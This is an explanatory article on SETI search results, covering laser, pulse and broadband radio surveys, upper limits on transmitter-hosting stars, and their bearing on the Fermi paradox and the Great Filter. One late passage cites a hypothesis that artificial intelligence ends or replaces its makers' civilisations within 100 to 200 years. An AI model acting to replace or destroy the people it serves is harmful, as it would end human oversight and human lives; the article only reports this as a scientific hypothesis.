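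Three candidates remain unexplained, two from red dwarfs and one from a pulsating red giant. Red dwarfs can produce narrow lines when they flare, and Fields and Goodman do not rule out a natural origin. They calculate that a 700-watt laser with a 10-metre mirror could account for the candidate from the red dwarf GJ 317, which is 15 parsecs away. If all three are natural or terrestrial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.11% of stars. Counting all three as possible lasers raises the limit to 0.27%. Both limits are slightly too low. The test that rejected overly narrow lines also rejected 8% of known atmospheric lines, which resemble laser lines, so it would presumably reject a similar share of real lasers.

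All three papers assume a 10-metre mirror, but their power thresholds are not quite comparable. Tellis and Marcy place the edge of the beam farther out, so their beam covers about four times the area that the other two papers assume and requires about four times the power.

### Searches for nanosecond pulses

A laser can also outshine its star by emitting its energy in very short pulses. In a billionth of a second, a 1-metre telescope collects at most one photon from a typical nearby star, so several photons arriving together would stand out, even if spread over many wavelengths. Pulse searches use two or three fast detectors and require all of them to register the flash at once, which excludes most electrical noise.

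*Search for Nanosecond Optical Pulses from Nearby Solar-Type Stars* (Howard and colleagues, 2004) reports about 16,000 observations with telescopes at Harvard and Princeton, which could detect pulses of roughly 100 photons per square metre. Hanna and colleagues (2009) observed 187 stars for ten minutes each with STACEE, an array of large mirrors built for gamma-ray astronomy, and could detect pulses of about 10 photons per square metre. Neither group found a convincing signal. For STACEE, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of stars with a detectable laser, provided that each laser sent at least one pulse toward Earth during the ten minutes its star was observed.

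Ordinary spectra can also reveal laser pulses if the pulses come often enough, because the detector adds up light throughout an exposure. Tellis and Marcy needed about 50,000 photons to reach a 76-square-metre mirror in ten minutes for a detection. A laser that flashed once a second would reach that total with 1.1 photons per square metre in each pulse. If it flashed only once during the exposure, the pulse would need about 660 photons per square metre, and the dedicated pulse searches would be more sensitive. Those searches are also better for pulses that cover a broad range of wavelengths, because a spectrograph would spread the light too thinly to detect.

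### Why a radio transmitter might use a wide band

Narrow tones make sense for a transmitter with little power to spare, but Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, argues that a nearby civilisation trying to make contact would have plenty of power. It could use large space telescopes to identify nearby planets with life, land and oceans. Zuckerman guesses that there would be about 600 within 200 parsecs and imagines a separate 60-megawatt transmitter pointed at each. A solar collector 200 metres on a side, orbiting a Sun-like star at half the Earth–Sun distance, could power one transmitter.

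If the beam were just wide enough to cover Earth's orbit with some margin, the signal from 200 parsecs away would be about two billion times as strong as the faintest tone Breakthrough Listen's software could detect in a five-minute observation at Green Bank. The operators could spread that power over gigahertz of bandwidth, and ordinary sky surveys would still detect it easily. The antenna would be the hardest part to build, because such a narrow beam at 10 GHz requires an array about 1,000 kilometres across. Zuckerman also restricts the argument to civilisations doing their technological best to be noticed.

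Broadband signals could also be unintentional. Earth's radio leakage used to come mainly from a few powerful broadcasters, but much of it now comes from vast numbers of weak digital transmitters. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, estimates the total at about 400 watts per hertz near 1.4 GHz. A civilisation that used a thousand times as much power as humanity would emit 4 × 10⁵ watts per hertz if its leakage grew in proportion to its power use. From a distance, millions of overlapping transmissions would look like a faint, steady radio source. Doppler drift hardly affects such a signal, so astronomers could add up hundreds of hours of data without searching through drift rates. But many natural objects also emit broadband radio waves.

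### The VLA Sky Survey search

Zuckerman thought it premature to derive a numerical limit from existing radio surveys, because they cover so little of the spectrum. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft 2026) derives one for the band those surveys cover best. The VLA Sky Survey used the Very Large Array in New Mexico to map the sky north of declination −40° at 2–4 GHz, observing each position up to four times between 2017 and 2026, for a few seconds each time. Croft selected nearly all main-sequence stars (ordinary hydrogen-burning stars like the Sun) within 100 parsecs in that area and calculated each star's position on the date of its first image.

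Croft first matched the stars to catalogued radio sources. To estimate how many matches would occur by chance, Croft shifted every star by 3 arcminutes in a random direction and repeated the matching ten times. The real positions gave 54 matches within 1 arcsecond, compared with an average of 3.4 for the shifted positions. A statistical model that accounted for position errors left 51 secure matches, of which an estimated 1.5 were coincidences.

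Fifty of the 51 were known kinds of natural emitters, such as flare stars and close binaries, and 49 of those also emitted X-rays, a sign of magnetic activity. The exception was a radio source beside a red dwarf 98 parsecs away. By 2024 the star had moved to 1.1 arcseconds from the source. The source is probably a background galaxy, though the observations are not enough to tell whether it stayed still.

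Croft then measured the radio brightness at the position of almost every star in every available image, whether or not the catalogue listed a source there, and did the same at eight nearby control positions. This produced 161 further detections, most of them from stars with known activity. Brightness alone cannot distinguish a transmitter from a stellar flare, so Croft set rules for which detections would count as possible transmitters:

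- At 32,985 apparently single stars of types A to K, a range that includes the Sun, any detection counted.
- At red dwarfs and probable multiple stars, a detection counted only above 10¹⁰ watts per hertz, which is brighter than nearly all plausible flares.
- At 2,251 stars that were strongly active or belonged to known classes of radio emitters, no detection counted.

Under these rules, one star had a steady signal, compared with 1.3 expected by chance, and the radio source was 1.8 arcseconds from the star. Three stars had a signal in at least one image, compared with 1.9 expected by chance. Croft added the rule about multiple stars after seeing the data. Without it, seven stars would have had steady signals, compared with 1.6 expected, and Croft attributes the excess to active companion stars.

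The resulting 95% limits apply to steady transmitters that spread their power across 2–4 GHz:

- 5.3% of eligible A-to-K stars above an EIRP of 2 × 10¹⁶ watts
- 0.13% above 2 × 10¹⁷ watts
- 0.015% above 2 × 10¹⁸ watts (0.028% without the rule about multiple stars)
- 0.0023% of all stars except the 2,251 excluded ones, above 2.2 × 10¹⁹ watts

The last threshold is about a million times the EIRP of the Arecibo radar. The survey could exclude leakage at Garrett's level from only one individual star, Barnard's star, 1.8 parsecs away. It could detect leakage like Earth's only out to about a quarter of a light year.

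Zuckerman's 60-megawatt transmitter would have been easy to detect around any of the stars measured if it had operated in this band and spread its power over a wide range of frequencies. If it had sent a narrow tone, as in Zuckerman's calculation, the survey's software would almost certainly have deleted the signal as radio interference.

### Why the percentages do not form one scale

The table compares a limit from each kind of search. The powers for the two radio searches assume a dish with Arecibo's gain.

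| Signal | Stars | Minimum EIRP (watts) | Transmitter power needed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow radio tone, 1.8–2.8 GHz (Breakthrough Listen) | 1,005 | 7 × 10¹² | 350 kilowatts | 0.60% |
| Broadband radio, 2–4 GHz (Croft) | 32,666 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 100 gigawatts | 0.015% |
| Continuous visible laser (Tellis and Marcy) | 5,600 | about 10²² | up to 13 megawatts, 10-metre mirror | 0.054% |

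The order of the three searches depends on whether they are ranked by percentage, EIRP, transmitter power or the aiming required. The broadband search sets the lowest upper limit on the percentage of stars with transmitters, but a transmitter would need roughly 300,000 times as much power to be detected in it as in the narrowband search. The laser search is the least sensitive of the three by EIRP, but a laser needs far less power than the broadband transmitter because its beam is so narrow. The narrow beam also makes a laser much less likely to hit Earth by accident.

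The percentages also cannot be added to give a limit on the share of stars with any transmitter, because the samples and thresholds differ and a civilisation might transmit in the infrared, at other radio frequencies or at lower power. Deriving a limit on civilisations from a limit on one kind of transmitter requires assuming what fraction of civilisations use that kind. For example, if one in ten civilisations aimed a sufficiently powerful visible laser at Earth, the laser limit of 0.054% would allow up to 0.54% of stars to have a civilisation.

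## What the limits imply for the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the extraterrestrials were. The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations. Some of them should have had time to reach Earth or to build something that astronomers could see. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the apparent absence of extraterrestrials. People often cite failed radio searches as part of the paradox, but it depends mostly on the lack of evidence that extraterrestrials have ever reached Earth.

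### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the paradox into an argument about humanity's future:

1. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and competition rewards those who spread. Some descendants of a long-lived technological civilisation would therefore probably colonise other stars, even if most preferred to stay at home.
2. Colonisation would be fast by cosmic standards and would visibly change the places it reached, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.
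3. Astronomers see nothing of the kind. Lifeless physical processes explain the Solar System, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well.
4. So none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars in our past universe has given rise to such an expansion.
5. At least one step between a lifeless star system and an expanding civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

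The steps include the origin of self-reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity has already passed the improbable steps if they are among these, but will probably fail too if they lie between our present stage and colonisation. Hanson thinks most of the filter is biological. He estimates that eleven steps that each cut the odds by an average factor of 100 would be enough, with nine in biology, one for a suitable planet and one for avoiding self-destruction.

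The early appearance of life on Earth does not show that life starts easily. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every hard step happened in time, so we can infer little from the dates in the fossil record about how hard the hardest steps were.

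Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, concluded that finding life on Mars would be bad news. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more past steps as the filter. Bostrom adds that a filter in our future would have to stop virtually every civilisation. A technology that nearly all civilisations discover and nearly always destroys them might do this, but asteroid impacts would not, since some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid them.

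### Colonisation and radio silence

Bostrom's argument rests mostly on the lack of visitors, though he also mentions the lack of radio signals. Self-replicating probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, or within about twenty million at a hundredth of the speed of light. Only one civilisation would need to launch them, even if all the others chose not to.

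Radio and laser surveys test for civilisations that stay near their own star and transmit, which would leave no such trace. Detecting one would show that the steps up to human-level technology are not improbable enough to explain the empty sky, so Hanson considers a signal bad news and is encouraged when a search finds nothing.

The limits so far offer only slight reassurance that the Great Filter is behind us. To leave no expanding civilisation among 10²¹ stars, the filter must reduce the chance that a star produces one by about 21 factors of ten. Even if every civilisation ran a detectable transmitter all the time, an upper limit of 0.1% of stars hosting transmitters would place only three of those factors before the transmitting stage. The other 18 could lie anywhere, including in our future.

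Wright and colleagues criticise the evidence against colonisation for assuming that any spacecraft reaching the Solar System would have led to a permanent settlement on Earth. Humans have had aircraft for decades and can cross the planet in days, yet most spots on Earth show no obvious sign of humans. Astronomers have hardly searched the Solar System for alien machines, so they cannot be confident that it contains none.

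Limits on engineering in other galaxies are also loose. An infrared search of 100,000 galaxies (Griffith and colleagues, 2015, cited by Wright and colleagues) found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. A civilisation using a tenth of the starlight could have escaped notice. Radio surveys add little. *Constraints on extragalactic transmitters via Breakthrough Listen observations of background sources* (Garrett and Siemion, 2022) identifies 143,024 catalogued objects, mostly beyond the Milky Way, in 469 fields that Breakthrough Listen had observed. They include a pair of colliding galaxies about 40 million parsecs away. At that distance, Green Bank could detect only transmitters with an EIRP above roughly 10²⁴ watts, so a civilisation using weaker transmitters could fill both galaxies undetected.

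### How many transmitters could still exist

If at most 0.1% of stars have a transmitter, as Enriquez and colleagues concluded, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could contain up to 100 million of them. With the corrected limit of 1.7%, it could contain up to 1.7 billion. Margot's limit of 0.0063% allows about 6 million, but applies only to transmitters roughly 10,000 times as powerful as those Enriquez and colleagues searched for.

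These counts apply a limit from 692 stars, all within 50 parsecs of the Sun, to the whole Galaxy. Nobody knows whether transmitters are equally common near the Galactic centre or in the outer disc. The counts also leave out transmitters that are too weak to detect, operate at other frequencies or point away from Earth.

Jill Tarter has long argued that such searches provide little evidence about whether anyone is out there. She compares the searching done by 2010 to checking the ocean for fish by dipping in one drinking glass, and Wright and colleagues repeat the comparison. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* converts her estimates into a range of 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres of seawater. A drinking glass falls near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

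Wright and colleagues agree with her conclusion. They note that the survey of 692 stars could not rule out a network of continuous 1-megawatt transmitters, radiating in all directions and spaced only 0.3 parsecs apart. That spacing is less than a quarter of the distance between the Sun and its nearest neighbour.

But a glass of seawater without fish does rule out an ocean with several fish in every glass. So how much a search that finds nothing should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand.

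### A worked example

Bayes' theorem updates the prior probability of each possible fraction of stars with transmitters, f, after a search finds nothing. It multiplies each prior probability by the chance of finding nothing if that fraction were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a perfect search of 1,000 stars, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose someone has no idea even of the order of magnitude of f and spreads their belief evenly over its logarithm, from 10⁻¹² to 1. Each of the twelve factors of ten then has a probability of one twelfth. The search changes their beliefs as follows:

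| Fraction of stars with transmitters | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 17% | 0.00002% |
| Above 0.1% | 25% | 1.1% |
| Above one in a million | 50% | 31% |
| Above 10⁻¹⁰ (ten in the Galaxy) | 83% | 77% |

The search nearly rules out fractions well above one in a thousand but provides little information about smaller ones. If one star in a million had a transmitter, a search of 1,000 stars would find nothing 99.9% of the time. In effect, the result removes the top 3.25 of the twelve factors of ten, which changes the last probability in the table from 10/12 to 6.75/8.75.

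Someone might start out 99% sure that more than 1% of stars have transmitters, with that belief spread evenly in the logarithm of the fraction f between 1% and 100%, and the remaining 1% spread over smaller fractions down to 10⁻¹². After the same search, their probability that f exceeds 1% would fall to about one in 10,000. The search would barely change the estimate of someone who expects a few thousand transmitters in the Galaxy.

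Searching more stars lowers the probability only slowly. A perfect search of a million stars, Breakthrough Listen's original goal, would lower it from the starting value of 83% to 65%. If transmitters pointed at Earth only 0.1% of the time, the search of 1,000 stars would lower it by only half a percentage point. The choice of prior has a larger effect than either search. Extending the prior's range down to 10⁻²⁰ would lower the starting probability from 83% to 50% without any observations.

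### Signals from the rest of the Galaxy

Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, applied similar reasoning to a model of the whole Galaxy. In their model, each transmitter radiates in all directions for some number of years, filling an expanding shell of space with radio waves. Astronomers can detect the signal only while the shell is passing Earth. If transmitters have switched on at a steady rate, the average number of signals crossing Earth equals the average number of transmitters now operating in the Galaxy.

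They also gave every order of magnitude equal weight, then adjusted the prior for past searches, which they assumed had ruled out transmitters with Arecibo's EIRP within about 40 light years. This gave a probability of about 46% that, on average, at least one such signal crosses Earth. If a search of the entire sky found nothing within 500 light years, a region with about a million stars, the probability would fall to 33%. That region contains about one in 100,000 of the Galaxy's stars, so it could easily contain no transmitters even if thousands were operating elsewhere.

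If a search out to 1,000 light years found nothing, there would still be a more than 10% chance that over 100 signals cross Earth. A search would have to find nothing out to about 40,000 light years to show that such transmitters are unlikely anywhere in the Galaxy, which would require telescopes thousands of times as sensitive as today's. But a single detection within 1,000 light years would make it almost certain that more than 100 signals cross Earth, because a search of so small a region would be very unlikely to find a transmitter if the Galaxy had only a few.

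Each transmitter in the model radiates Arecibo's EIRP in every direction, which would take roughly as much power as humanity uses in total. Grimaldi and Marcy argue that beamed transmitters would add little to the number of signals unless their operators deliberately aimed at Earth. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) proposes using this kind of analysis to work out in advance how much unsuccessful searching would make further searches hard to justify.

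### Whether an empty Galaxy should surprise anyone

The Fermi paradox also rests on the expectation that other civilisations exist. This expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation, several fractions (such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins) and the average lifetime of a civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor.

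"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors are multiplied to estimate the fraction of stars with a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average value of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in the Galaxy, and the chance of an empty Galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random from their ranges leaves the Galaxy empty 21% of the time, because several low values sometimes occur together. Both calculations give the same average number of civilisations, but in the second, a few simulated galaxies with many civilisations account for much of that average.

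For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues assigned each factor a range that reflected current scientific knowledge. The mean number of civilisations came out at 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They then updated the result on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability that we are alone in the Galaxy | Probability that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
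| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-spanning civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The search of 1,000 stars raises the probability by only one percentage point. Even this overstates the effect, because the calculation assumes that astronomers would detect any civilisation, whereas real surveys can detect only those with a suitable transmitter. The absence of settlement has a far larger effect, but only if civilisations tend to settle other stars and astronomers would recognise the results. The more likely astronomers are to miss signs of settlement, the closer the probability stays to 52%.

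The high starting probability comes mostly from uncertainty about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues describe that rate with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, they still get a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Someone who believed that chemistry confined the rate to within a few orders of magnitude of the curve's central value would not get this result. No experiment has yet narrowed the rate that far, so a wide range seems reasonable, but the 52% figure depends on that judgement.

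The same uncertainty leads them to place the filter in the past, because evidence of absence most reduces the estimates of the most uncertain factors. Finding no civilisation among 1,000 stars cuts the median share of planets with life from 64% to 9%, but the median lifetime of a civilisation only from 1 million years to 860,000. They conclude that the failure to find other civilisations is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. This conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

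### What few transmitters would mean for humanity

Even a complete census of the Galaxy's transmitters would not show where the filter lies. The number operating at any time is the rate at which civilisations arise, multiplied by their average lifetime and by the share transmitting detectably towards Earth. Very different galaxies can therefore contain the same number:

| Hypothetical galaxy | New civilisations | Average lifetime | Share transmitting towards Earth | Transmitters now |
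|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare origins | One per million years | 100 million years | All | 100 |
| Short lifetimes | One per century | 10,000 years | All | 100 |
| Mostly silent | One per century | 10 million years | 0.1% | 100 |

The galaxy could appear mostly silent because only one civilisation in a thousand transmits all the time, or because all of them transmit for just an hour every six weeks. A survey that observed each star once could not distinguish these cases, nor could it tell whether civilisations rarely arise or soon die out. If they rarely arise, humanity has already passed the Great Filter, but if they soon die out, the filter may still lie ahead.

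*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that artificial intelligence ends civilisations within 100 to 200 years, which would leave only one or two transmitting in the Galaxy at once. The main objection is that machines capable of replacing their makers could also spread between the stars. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that we should expect a civilisation with such machines to send out at least quiet probes.

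Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, connect the number of transmitting civilisations to the number of expanding ones. They call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet otherwise. They argue that humanity seems to have appeared early, because if evolution must pass several hard steps, most advanced life should arise much later, on planets of long-lived stars. They propose that loud civilisations will fill the universe before then and leave no room for latecomers. In their model, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we see none because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and would reach us soon after their light.

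If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones that last a million years on average, the number of quiet ones depends on the chance that a quiet one becomes loud. To expect even one other quiet civilisation active in the Galaxy today, that chance must be below about one in ten million. By the same scaling, the 6 million transmitters that Margot's limit allows would require a chance of about one in 60 trillion, if each belonged to a separate civilisation. That many transmitting civilisations would imply that almost none ever expand, which would be a bad sign for humanity's own chances of expanding. However, the argument assumes that humanity is especially early, which is not the case if evolution needs fewer than three hard steps and planets do not stay habitable for much longer than Earth.

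Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested whether discovering life elsewhere would be bad news. They write p for the probability that a suitable planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q for the probability that such a civilisation then becomes visible across the universe. Since there are perhaps 10²² suitable planets and no visible civilisation, p × q must be tiny. Finding life elsewhere would suggest that p is larger than we thought, so q should be smaller.

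Verendel and Häggström's calculation confirmed this when they treated the probabilities of the separate steps as independent, whether they spread those probabilities evenly on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The result reversed when they assumed that all the steps were equally probable. Finding simple life then raised the estimate of q as well, because it suggested that complexity in general arises easily in the universe. They consider that assumption too extreme, but they show that a milder version, which allows every combination of probabilities, can also reverse the result.

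The implications of a search that finds nothing also depend on the prior. If the steps are independent, finding no transmitters lowers the estimate of p and makes humanity's prospects look slightly better. If the steps are strongly correlated, it lowers the estimates of both p and q and makes those prospects look slightly worse.
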